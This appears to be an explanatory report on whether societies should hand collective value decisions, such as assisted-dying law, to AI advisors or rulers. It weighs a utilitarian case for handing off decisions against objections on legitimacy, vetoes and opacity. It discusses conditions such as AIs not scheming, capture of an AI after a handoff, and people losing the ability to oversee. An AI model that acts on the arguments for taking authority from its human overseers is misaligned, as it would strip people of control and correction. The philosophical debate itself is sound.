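# Should people settle value questions themselves when AI could answer them better?

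## What is at stake when an AI advises on values

A value question is about what matters or what ought to be done, and facts alone do not settle it. People answer such questions for themselves every day, but some answers, such as laws and constitutional rules, bind a whole group. These are collective value decisions. Until recently, people made them by arguing with one another in parliaments, courts and citizens' assemblies. An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends an answer and leaves people free to reject it. Such systems can now join the argument, and they work far faster than any assembly. If their answers are also better than those people reach unaided, people need a reason to keep working out answers themselves.

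Assisted dying is a good test case. A country has to decide whether doctors may help a dying person to end their life and, if so, who qualifies and what checks apply. France has just done this through a slow process that began in September 2022, when President Macron announced a national debate. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a consultative assembly of the French state, convened 184 citizens chosen by lot. They met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023 and questioned nearly sixty experts and public figures. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life* (2023) puts the convention's cost at about five million euros. 76% of the members favoured opening access to assisted dying and 23% opposed it.

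Parliament needed three more years. Not all of that time was spent deliberating, since the dissolution of the National Assembly interrupted the first bill (Mehr Demokratie, *France legalises assisted dying following a citizens’ assembly*, 2026). The National Assembly gave its final approval in July 2026 by 291 votes to 241 (Corbet and Petrequin, *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*, 2026). After review by the Constitutional Council, the law appeared in the official journal on 19 August (RTL, *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français*, 2026). An AI advisor given the same testimony could draft a law in an hour, with reasons and replies to the likely objections.

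Long human debate doesn't always end in a stable answer either. In September 2026 the House of Commons rejected an assisted-dying bill for England and Wales by 286 votes to 270. A year earlier it had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). Members may have had good reasons to change their minds, but such a reversal makes it harder to assume that a parliament's answer to a value question is the reliable one.

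### Which parts of the question are factual

Much of the dispute over assisted dying is about how well safeguards work, and help from an AI is least controversial on that question. The English bill would have covered adults with fewer than six months to live, so it matters whether doctors can tell who they are. Pylas reports that Zubir Ahmed, a cancer surgeon and member of parliament, told the Commons he is "as often wrong as I am right" about this. In Queensland, a person died after swallowing a lethal substance prescribed for their spouse. The coroner who investigated judged the state's rules on self-administration inadequate to prevent deliberate misuse, according to *Should self‐administered voluntary assisted dying be supervised?* (Close, Del Villar and White, 2025).

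Reporting rates are another example. The review *Assisted death in eating disorders* cites research finding that Belgian doctors did not report half of assisted deaths, and puts the unreported share in the Netherlands at about 20%, down from 46% in 2001. In 92% of the unreported Belgian cases, the doctor did not regard the act as euthanasia, which points at least partly to confusion over what the word covers rather than evasion. An AI advisor that could sort out such evidence would be useful to everyone in the debate, but a legislator could accept all these findings and still vote either way.

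The remaining question is how to weigh a person's control over their own death against the protection of people whom others might pressure into dying. Germany's attempt to legislate isolates this question unusually well. The Federal Constitutional Court had already ruled in 2020 that people have a right to seek help in ending their lives, so parliament argued mainly about the terms. Gerber and Fischer (2026), in *Pinpointing the politics of passing away*, studied 108 speeches from the debates, along with written declarations and questions to experts. Both main camps appealed to autonomy and to the good of the patient. They disagreed about whether the law should guard more against turning away someone who qualifies or helping someone to die who does not. Both competing bills failed in July 2023.

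Better data would not have ended the quarrel, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a request is free, informed and within the rules. Let *G* be the harm of granting a request that should have failed, and *R* the harm of refusing one that should have succeeded. Approving a request does less expected harm than refusing it when (1 − *p*)*G* is smaller than *pR*, or when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *R*). Someone who thinks a wrongful death is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal will approve only when more than 90% sure, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad will approve when more than 50% sure. Research can improve the estimate of *p*, but the ratio of *G* to *R* has to come from a judgment about what matters, so an AI that proposes a ratio is answering a value question. Some objections do not fit the formula. The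 Catholic archbishop Richard Moth called the English bill "wrong in principle", an objection that would apply however low the error rate was.

The two parts are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. In the report CESE published, French opponents of assisted dying asked whether anyone can form a wish to die without influence from family, religion and society. If an old woman wants to die because she feels she is a burden, whether she has been coerced or has made a choice for a reason depends partly on how one defines a free choice. An AI asked only for the facts about coercion must define it before counting cases, and choosing a definition involves a value judgment.

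### Four ways to divide the work

A group has process ownership of a decision when it reached the decision through its own reasoning and can give its own reasons for it. How much ownership the group keeps depends on what the AI does.

| Arrangement | What happens with assisted dying | Process ownership |
|---|---|---|
| People decide alone | Members of an assembly hear witnesses, argue, and write their own proposals | Plainly present |
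| AI organises their discussion | The AI checks facts and drafts summaries; members argue and vote | Present, if members can correct the drafts |
| AI recommends and people decide | The AI proposes a law with reasons; members adopt, amend or reject it | In doubt |
| AI decides | The AI sets the law and people live under it | Plainly absent |

Members of the French convention had help from facilitators, fact-checkers on request, and writers who turned the notes of sub-groups into text, as the Bertelsmann Stiftung describes. An AI could do all three jobs, and it would be odd to say that the conclusions were then no longer the members' own. The writer's job needs the most care, because a summary that drops the minority's best argument changes what the members go on to discuss, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The convention's report set out seven arguments in favour of assisted dying and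 then five against, so members on the losing side could still find their reasons in it.

The hard case is an AI that makes recommendations. Suppose an AI recommends the same draft law to two assemblies, limiting assisted dying to people with a terminal illness, and both adopt it word for word. Members of the first assembly have worked through the argument and accept it themselves, while members of the second voted yes because the AI is usually right. Now a patient with a painful but non-terminal disease asks why the law excludes her. A member of the first assembly might answer that "intolerable suffering" is subjective and hard to measure, so a law that relied on it would be hard to apply. This reason came up in England's citizens' jury on assisted dying, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) commissioned. The patient may find it a poor reason, but she has someone to argue with.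 A member of the second assembly can only refer her to the AI. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says it, without grasping why it is true. The votes and the statute are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether a group owns its decision.

In the last row of the table, people have made a handoff, which means they have given AI systems the authority to make decisions as well as advise on them. A handoff can be more or less complete. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate on military drones. With a human "in the loop", the machine acts only on command; with a human "on the loop", it acts by itself but a person can override it; with the human "out of the loop", nobody can override it. A parliament that kept a veto over laws written by an AI would be on the loop.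 The veto would protect people against a disastrous law, but it would not give them reasons of their own for the laws they let through.

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, reports an argument from recent political philosophy against rule by an AI, even one that served people's interests. On this view, a voice in politics lets people see their social world as "of our own making", and without it they would feel like strangers in that world. He is unsure how much weight this deserves, and thinks many would accept that feeling in return for a large reduction in injustice. Price and Vold call a related worry the "destination" problem. If an AI reliably guides people to better conduct, they may lose their autonomy, perhaps without noticing.

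It is easy to exaggerate how many people reason through a value question when humans decide it without AI. In the French convention, some 184 people did. Their manifesto invited fellow citizens to take up the question in turn, but the Bertelsmann Stiftung found the convention's connection with the wider public too weak. For most French people, "people decide alone" meant that a few hundred other people decided. AI advice should be compared with that arrangement, not with a whole nation thinking the matter through.

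### Legitimacy

People can own a decision without having the right to impose it on others. A decision procedure is legitimate when it has the right to bind the people subject to it. The French convention had process ownership but not legitimacy in this sense. Claire Thoury, president of the council that organised it, said in CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026) that conventions replace neither Parliament nor political decision. Parliament does have the right to bind, and its vote applies to millions of people who have barely thought about assisted dying.

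Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision procedure legitimate. Instrumentalism holds that only the quality of its results can justify it. Proceduralism holds that how it treats people can justify it apart from its results, for example by letting them take part and understand what is going on. Danaher prefers a mixed view, on which both matter, because he thinks each pure view goes wrong. Pure instrumentalism would permit officials to treat a witness cruelly if that made the verdict more accurate, and pure proceduralism would approve a respectful, participatory process even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

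Danaher recognises that the example of the witness is less decisive than it looks, because an instrumentalist can count the witness's suffering among the results and condemn the cruelty on that ground. He also doubts whether any pure instrumentalists exist. The mixed view avoids having to classify the suffering, since it counts against the procedure whether it is treated as a result or as part of the procedure itself.

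For a pure instrumentalist, the four arrangements differ only in the laws they produce, so if the AI writes the best law on assisted dying, the AI should write it. A strict proceduralist gives little weight to the AI's accuracy. Anyone in between needs to know how good the AI's answers are and what people lose by not reaching the answers themselves, and must then decide how to weigh one against the other. How to weigh them is itself a value question, and a country that asked the AI to settle it would already have gone some way towards a handoff. The same difficulty arises in an older debate about epistocracy, rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, and in newer worries about opacity, meaning reasoning that the people it governs cannot follow.

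### What a "better" answer could be

So far this report has relied heavily on the word "better" without defining it. The word has at least three senses, and an AI could do well on one and badly on another.

An answer can be better because it is truer. If there is a fact about whether someone facing twenty years of pain has as strong a claim to assistance as someone facing six months, a law that reflects that fact is better, whatever voters think. For example, the "algocrat" in Lechterman's thought experiment reads everything humanity has digitised and then follows its own judgment about justice.

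An answer can also be better because it is closer to what people would endorse after reflecting on the evidence and the strongest objections. This differs from giving people what they currently seem to want. Lechterman uses this distinction to criticise schemes that would infer the public will from online behaviour, which may reflect people's vices more accurately than their values. Reflection may not change people's opinions, though. Of the 28 members of the English jury who voted after eight weeks of study, 20 (71%) supported a change in the law, compared with 68% and 70% in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' two national surveys. The match proves little, because the organisers had picked jurors to mirror existing attitudes and 28 people is a very small sample. Still, the jury may have spent its eight weeks mainly on conditions and reasons, and its headline verdict may have been easy to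 predict.

An answer can also be better because it is more acceptable to all sides. Some jurors wanted to limit assisted dying to terminal illness because they expected such a law to win more support. Legislators can sensibly care about that, but it is no reason to think that the patient with twenty years of pain has the weaker claim. An AI that was very good at finding compromises might recommend the terminal-illness rule, while one that was very good at moral philosophy might reject it, and either could fairly be called the better advisor.

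Which sense people use depends partly on their view of morality. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. For them the first sense is straightforward, and an AI could in principle be better than people at ethics, much as it might be better than a surgeon at prognosis. Anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Many of them think a "better" answer is one that fits people's own commitments after reflection, so France and England might rightly arrive at different laws. Neither view settles what to do about the AI. A realist can hold that knowing the truth gives nobody the right to enforce it. An anti-realist has to allow that an AI might predict the outcome of people's reflection more accurately than they can, and must then explain why people should still reflect for themselves.

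### Four positions and the points that divide them

There are four main positions on when a society should rely on its own reasoning. The first is that the better judge should decide, because a society that rejects better answers imposes worse laws on its members. The second is that better judgment gives no right to rule, so even a correct law on assisted dying needs further authority. The third is that people must work out their own values, because an answer they have merely been given cannot replace one they understand. The fourth is that AI should help people reason but leave the conclusions to them.

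Evidence bears on four of the points in dispute. The first is whether an AI's answers to value questions are better, and how people could tell without already knowing the right answers. The second is whether people who have heard an AI's recommendation still decide for themselves or only ratify it. The third is whether people value and accept a law more because they made it, or care mostly about what it contains. The fourth is when deliberation is worth the time it takes. Delay does more harm in some decisions than in others, and deliberation helps most where a mistake would be hard to undo.

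## The case for letting the better judge decide

Lechterman imagines an AI that reliably makes better policy than people do, after engineers have dealt with its biases and its vulnerability to hacking. He says a consistent instrumentalist, who judges political systems by their results, must then regard delegating political decisions to it as "a moral obligation". A worse law harms people other than those who chose it, and knowing that human beings wrote it would be little comfort to them. If a parliament turns down the AI's better law on assisted dying, some patients will suffer for years because the parliament's version wrongly excludes them, and others will die because its safeguards are weaker.

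*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of this position. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could shape the long-run future. He thinks people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, but only to AIs that reason about morality and revise their values in response to good arguments. He would be very worried about an AI that locked in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century.

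Decisions about values could pass to AI in several ways. Voters might elect AI representatives. States might give political rights to digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), and these could come to outnumber people. Or AIs might take over one decision after another, much as each generation takes over from the last.

### Virtue, intellect and speed

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. He argues that evolution shaped human beings without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim directly at good character, so he sees no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate an AI could be. He already finds AI models kinder and more reflective than people, and he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. This is thin evidence, because a chatbot that gives measured answers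 has little to gain from giving worse ones, while a president faces donors, rivals and voters. Anyone considering handing decisions to an AI needs to know how it would behave with a president's power.

The argument from intellect is stronger, because it doesn't require the AI to be wiser about ethics. A world with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would face problems such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop a small group with new weapons from destroying a civilisation. These problems mix facts with values, and an AI could answer them better than people just by understanding the facts better. Some might also need an answer faster than any human institution could give one.

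The case for deferring to AI on ethics itself starts with humanity's moral record. The essay quotes Williams's (2015) challenge, in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, to name one society, other than our own, that did not practise systematic discrimination, start unnecessary wars and torture prisoners. Many of the people responsible thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation without such a blind spot.

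Williams also argues from the number of things that could be wrong. Suppose someone considers fifteen practices and is 95% sure of each one that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, so at least one catastrophe is more likely than not. If a single mistake would make several of the judgments wrong together, they are not independent, and the chance that all fifteen are right is higher. Williams still thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer and some items deserve less than 95% confidence.

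He wants a society that makes faster intellectual progress and can change course easily, for example through laws that lapse unless legislators renew them. He does not conclude that someone else should decide. His argument supports a handoff only if AIs would also make fewer moral errors than people, but AIs learn from the writings of the societies he describes. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that AIs could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if they could not, they would probably come closer than people.

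### Why advice might not be enough

An AI advisor could correct moral errors without ruling anyone, provided people listened. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would ignore the advice that matters most, such as advice about the suffering of wild animals. Almost every sentient being is a wild animal, yet most people have never considered whether this suffering matters, and he doubts they would care much if a superintelligent AI told them that it did. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely give it up. People also tend to have already corrected the errors they were willing to correct, so a good advisor's remaining recommendations would be the ones they resist most.

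This is his best argument against stopping at advice, because it applies even to a perfect advisor. But people would resist a terrible recommendation as well as a brilliant one, so their resistance is little evidence of which one they have been given. The argument also makes it hard to see how people would consent to a handoff. A public that refuses to rearrange its affairs for wild animals has an obvious reason not to empower an AI that would make those changes anyway. He replies that people already accept handing the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs. But people raise those generations and pass on much of what they believe, and they could not stay in charge even if they wanted to.

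He also thinks that near misses are worth very little. Take two leading theories about the value of populations. On totalism, a population is as good as the sum of the welfare in it. On critical-level theories, adding a happy life is an improvement only if the life is happy enough to pass some threshold. If the most efficient way to raise the sum is to create vast numbers of barely happy lives, a totalist might think the critical-level theorist's ideal world has about 1% of the value it could have had, while the critical-level theorist might think the totalist's ideal world is bad. He guesses that a future that AIs steer by a reasonable compromise between moral views has less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that a future that nobody steers by any particular set of values has less than a tenth of that. The default human-run future, which is of the second kind, would then have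 less than 1% of the value that was possible.

Much of the case for risking a handoff rests on these guesses, which depend on the idea that value keeps growing as happy beings multiply across space. Someone who thinks a just and flourishing Earth would already contain much of what matters has far less to gain from a handoff, and about as much to lose.

### Six conditions before a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog does not want a handoff yet. He sets six conditions for the AIs that would receive it:

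- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from good conduct when they could have misbehaved or from study of their inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people do not, and change their minds in response to evidence. Professional philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
- No lock-in: they stay willing to revise their values and do not try to make their current ones permanent.
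- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which is not true of current models.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions in question. Most decisions should pass to them only once they are immensely superior to people.
- Testing: they have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising people who still make the high-stakes decisions.

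The first two conditions are in tension. A reader commenting at Forethought asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that differed from them, and whether it would count as misaligned if it did. The condition as written rules out scheming, and an AI can disagree with people without scheming against them. But an AI that announced a surprising moral conclusion would look much the same whether it had found a truth or picked up a strange aim in training. People would have to tell which had happened without using their own moral views as the test.

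A second reader warned that the AI could be captured. States and companies can rewrite an AI, which nobody can do to a politician, so whoever holds that power would control every institution the AI runs. Bentham's Bulldog answered that an AI controlled by a corporation presumably would not be virtuous, and so would not qualify. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for the handoff and then alter it. The essay proposes safeguards, such as an international project to build the AIs, or a rule that models from rival companies must agree on a plan before governments hand over power. The reader thought a few actors could conspire to defeat that rule.

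The gap is serious because the six conditions cover the AI's character and abilities but not who can change them afterwards. Making the AI impossible to alter would close the gap, but Bentham's Bulldog also wants an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. A usurper could seize any mechanism that lets people take back control. Even without a usurper, the legal power to take back control might not be enough. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argued that people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to make such decisions themselves, and that their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost it.

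The testing period has a similar weakness. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust, which means relying on AIs not to harm people when they could. People would still make the decisions during the testing period, but if they could not follow the AI's reasoning, they would already have handed over a good deal of trust.

How well aligned an AI must be depends on how much people delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models a person who is unsure about an agent's beliefs, its values and its "reach", meaning the options open to it. The paper proves that she would rather delegate than decide for herself on every possible decision only if she would share the agent's preferences between options once she learned its beliefs and values. Few real agents would meet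 that condition. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, and it can be worthwhile even when the agent's values differ from hers, which is why people use financial advisors whose fees they would rather not pay.

A society that handed over most of its decisions would fall between these cases. It would need its decisions to go better in total, though not in every case. But that total would include decisions no parliament has faced, because an AI with greater reach can do things that people cannot, some of which could be very bad. The model therefore supports delegating particular decisions much more than it supports the general handoff that Bentham's Bulldog wants.

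### Would people lose their say?

A handoff might leave people with no vote, or with a vote that makes no difference. The mildest reply in the essay is that people already let representatives decide for them. But a French voter who dislikes the new law on assisted dying can vote against the deputies who passed it, or stand for election herself. The comparison holds for an AI president with a fixed term, but not for an AI that nobody could remove. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that children cannot vote, and that nobody asks people who know nothing about cancer which treatments to develop. But children get the vote when they grow up, and the cancer example works because its hard questions are mostly factual. Whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects is a value question, which doctors usually leave to the patient.

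He next replies that taking part in politics may have only instrumental value, in which case people lose nothing by giving it up for better decisions. He finds this plausible but does not try to establish it. The philosopher David Estlund, among others, denies that better judgment is enough to give anyone authority. Lechterman offers some indirect support by examining a rival view, that democracy is valuable because unequal power marks some people as superior to others. He thinks this view may give little reason to object to an AI ruler, which would not live among people as a member of society or collect privileges from them. That seems right for an AI that nobody owns. But if a company could alter the AI, the company's directors would be the kind of superiors that egalitarians object to.

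One reply to the complaint appeals to digital minds. If nearly all future beings are digital, a human electorate would also shut out almost everyone its decisions affect, and giving digital minds the vote would itself amount to a handoff, since they would win every election. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. Even if losing the vote harms people, he argues, a handoff would benefit billions of beings for each person harmed.

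Readers at Forethought disputed how many digital minds there would be. One saw no reason to expect many small minds, since developers might prefer a few enormous ones. Bentham's Bulldog answered that even a low chance of a few people creating vast numbers of digital minds would make most minds digital in expectation. The same reader's better objection was that powerful actors would mass-produce digital minds that voted in their interests. Universal suffrage works partly because nobody can create millions of adult citizens before an election.

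A deeper difficulty is that the reply gives digital minds a vote because decisions affect them, not because they are wise. This democratic principle counts against rule by a few excellent AI judges, which would exclude ordinary digital minds along with ordinary people. The reply is a good argument for extending rights to digital minds if they turn out to be conscious, but it does little to support letting the better judge decide.

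The last reply is a bargain in which people would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AIs would decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would get what they want this way, because common-sense morality is mainly about what happens on and around Earth. He admits the bargain could fail if the AIs' plans for distant space horrified people.

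A split that left people only the nearby resources might also be hard to enforce. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that a country or company that increased its energy a billionfold could come to dominate the others without using force. People who kept only the nearby share would therefore depend on the AIs' continued goodwill. Courts might not help. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which discusses agreements made before very advanced AI arrives, notes that contracts over future income typically aren't enforceable under common law and that agreements over future influence are legally murky.

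The bargain also narrows Bentham's Bulldog's case for a handoff, which no longer covers most of the collective value decisions that societies make now. If people keep control of Earth, the French keep control of the law on assisted dying, even if an AI would write a better one. He accepts that serious moral errors could continue nearby and thinks they are worth tolerating in exchange for good values elsewhere.

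### The veto argument

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that giving people a veto over an AI with better judgment would make decisions worse, because when the two disagree, the AI will usually be right. Letting a rank amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a similar problem with ordinary AI assistance. People can improve their results simply by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are, which raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, ethical and legal reasons aside.

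An invented example shows how good a veto has to be. Take a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Let the AI be right 90% of the time and people 70%. The competence gap, meaning the difference in reliability between those who would decide and those who would take over from them, is then 20 percentage points. If the two make their errors independently, the cases divide as follows:

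| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63% | 27% |
| AI wrong | 7% | 3% |

People and the AI disagree in 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of those 34, or about 79%. If people overruled it whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%.

People could use the veto more selectively. Suppose that, when they disagree with the AI, they overrule a share *t* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct answers. Accuracy is then 0.9 + 0.07*t* − 0.27*f*, so the veto helps only if *t* is more than about 3.9 times *f*. If people overruled 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers, accuracy would rise to about 93%. If they overruled 60% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers, it would fall to about 89%.

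A veto can therefore help if people know when they know better. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* examines whether people can improve a joint judgment with a language model that beats them at predicting the results of neuroscience studies. One requirement is that people be calibrated, meaning more confident when they are more likely to be right. The size of the gap between the person and the AI also matters. If the AI were right only 75% of the time, *t* would need to be just 1.3 times *f*, but at 99% it would need to be about 42 times *f*. Carlsen and the amateur are close to the 99% case. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a person working with a chess engine could once beat a stronger engine, and he expects a similar period for other decisions before AIs become too much better than people.

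It is doubtful that AI and human errors are independent, because AIs learn from human writing and may share human mistakes. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and people are right. If the AI is right 90% of the time and people 70%, the AI is right and people are wrong in *a* + 0.2 of cases, so the veto helps only if *t* is more than (*a* + 0.2)/*a* times *f*. If errors are independent, *a* is 0.07 and *t* must be more than 3.9 times *f*. If shared mistakes reduce *a* to 0.04, *t* must be more than 6 times *f*. If people are wrong every time the AI is, *a* is 0 and no veto can help. Even if people are right every time the AI is wrong, *t* must be more than 3 times *f*.

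The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which may understate the veto's value. Rejecting a new law usually leaves the old one in place, whereas a disastrous new law can do far more damage. If letting a bad answer through is ten times as harmful as blocking a good one, the veto is worth having whenever *t* is more than about 0.4 times *f*, and even people who overruled the AI at every disagreement would do more good than harm. Bentham's Bulldog would weight the errors the other way, since he expects people to block the most valuable advice. Whether the veto is worth having therefore depends partly on which error is worse, as does the question of assisted dying itself.

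Chess also has a winner, while a value question may have no correct answer. In that case, the figures of 90% and 70% are meaningless without a standard for judging the answers. If a good answer is one that people would endorse after reflection, then their rejecting the AI's answer after careful thought is evidence that it is wrong. If a good answer is instead one that all sides can accept, their rejection is part of what makes the AI's answer a bad one.

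Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AI should act like a parliament in which each moral theory has as many seats as it would have supporters after ideal reflection. A reader at Forethought objected that nobody has the data to allocate the seats. He said that people keep telling him why he voted for Brexit, and they are all wrong. Another reader suggested a comprehensive census of values, but a census would record what people think now, and the AI would still have to predict what they would think after reflection. Letting people consider the AI's proposals and reject some would be one way to check those predictions.

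## The case that better answers do not confer the right to rule

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should decide because they will make better decisions. Many political philosophers reject that inference. They can grant that an AI would write a better law on assisted dying than the French parliament did and still deny that it may impose that law on anyone. Their reasons differ, and some are stronger objections to rule by a human elite than to rule by an AI.

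### The argument for epistocracy

Danaher sets out the case for rule by those who know best in three premises, modelled on an argument that Estlund examines in *Democratic Authority* (2007):

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people ought to judge a procedure's legitimacy by its outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at recognising good outcomes.
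3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the power to decide.

It follows that a society is more likely to have legitimate government if it concentrates authority in an elite of good judges. Danaher counts as an elite any group that gets power because of its better judgment, even if it is better only on a few questions and only for a while. An AI that was better than parliament only at drafting safeguards would qualify.

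Strict proceduralists judge a procedure by its fairness rather than by its outcomes, because they doubt that anyone can say in advance what the ideal outcome is. Estlund replies that flipping a coin is also fair, and much cheaper than an election. Hardly anyone would accept laws made that way, so people must expect democracy to do better than chance.

Believers in the wisdom of crowds can reject the premise that a few people judge best. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, illustrates their view with a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a despot chooses correctly between two options 98% of the time, while each voter does so 52% of the time. If voters err independently, a majority vote of more than 2,633 people is more reliable than the despot. By the same arithmetic, a body the size of the French convention would be right only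 about 71% of the time, so the theorem supports mass electorates much more strongly than assemblies. Mulligan doubts that real electorates meet the theorem's conditions. Voters influence one another, and if the average voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the result worse.

Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that their knowledge gives them authority. Other critics agree, because they think legitimacy also depends on whether people can understand a decision, whether they have authorised it, or whether it leaves them equal to one another.

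### Expertise and authority

Estlund argues that knowing what the law should be is not enough to give a state authority or legitimacy. A state has authority, in his terms, when its commands create a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy when the way it makes its commands entitles it to enforce them. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon knows more than her patient, but it is mainly the patient's consent that gives her the right to operate. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

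Estlund looks for that basis in a justification acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He doesn't fully specify which views are disqualified, but they include those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race has a right to rule others. A view can be qualified without being true. Estlund argues that even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

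An AI could be in the pope's position. Suppose it correctly judges that someone facing twenty years of pain has as strong a claim to assistance as someone with six months to live. A citizen could doubt the AI's moral judgment without being crazy or vicious, so on Estlund's view, the AI's correctness would not justify imposing its law on her. Its record might not help, because people would have to judge that record by their own moral views. The objection is weaker on factual questions. If an AI had predicted thousands of patients' deaths more accurately than doctors had, it would be much harder to reasonably doubt its prognoses.

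Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters, and he uses the jury as his model. A jailer must not free a convict he believes is innocent, and the verdict binds him partly because trials tend to get the facts right. If juries decided at random, it would be hard to see why he should respect their verdicts. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way, within limits, even when the laws are unjust. To have this authority, democracy need only do better than chance and be the most reliable of the procedures that all qualified views could accept. The French law could therefore bind a patient it wrongly excludes, while a better law written by an AI could not.

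Estlund's reason for keeping the AI out of power would disappear if the AI's superiority became so plain that no one with a qualified view could deny it.

### Whether the same standard defeats democracy

John Stuart Mill wanted to give extra votes to better-educated people. As Mulligan explains, Estlund accepts that education improves political judgment but thinks a citizen might reasonably suspect that educated voters also have biases that cancel the benefit. Literacy, for example, is correlated with race and class, so giving literate people more power could silence those who know most about injustice. Estlund thinks people can reasonably suspect this without evidence, or even without being able to name the bias. Similarly, someone might accept that an AI has read more moral philosophy than any human and still suspect that training has given it the outlook of the company that built it.

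Mulligan replies that people can also raise this objection against democracy. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection fails if it would rule out every plausible form of government. Even if crowds are wise in principle, a citizen might reasonably think that voters' biases cancel the advantage. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that American voters underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and studies that found that racism lost Barack Obama votes in 2008. This is more evidence than Estlund demands for his suspicion about the educated.

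Estlund argues that democracy is the default. Anyone can lose a vote, but unequal suffrage also puts some people formally and permanently under others, which needs further justification. Mulligan answers that if coercion is what needs justifying, the default should be no government at all. He adds that American federal agencies already make binding rules largely outside the control of the people who must obey them. That example is less convincing, because voters choose the president who appoints the agencies' heads, whereas an AI lawmaker might answer to nobody.

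If Mulligan is right, Estlund's standard is too demanding, but it doesn't follow that those who know best should rule. Brennan goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* and defends restricting the vote to competent citizens. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that nobody should enforce such verdicts, even when they happen to be correct, and that citizens have the same right to competent decisions from voters. He concedes that the restriction would fail Estlund's test of being acceptable to all qualified views. But he thinks universal suffrage is the greater injustice, and that a restricted electorate would probably produce better results.

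Brennan is right that people can have a complaint about how others reached a decision as well as about what they decided. But his principle requires only that decision-makers be competent, not that they be the best available. Members of the French convention, who studied the evidence at length, would not violate it just because an AI could do better. It also does not favour an assembly that works through an argument over one that adopts the AI's draft on trust, since relying on a dependable source can be a competent way to decide.

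### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He calls a system algocratic when algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions in ways that limit what people can do. Officials in such a system may keep their posts but lose the ability to check the algorithms' output.

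Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. Unrelated products end up side by side, and workers need another algorithm's directions to find anything. They know the system saves space and time, but no person could keep track of its workings. Danaher fears that government could gradually reach the same state, as people adopt each new system for its good results and the systems become harder to follow.

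Danaher does not think it is enough for people to know a system's general purpose. If citizens are moral equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that produce its decisions, though not every technical detail. A patient whom the law excludes from assisted dying would need to hear more than that the AI's laws usually work well. He expects three obstacles to this understanding: commercial and official secrecy, systems that learn their own rules from data, and the number of algorithms that interact to produce a result.

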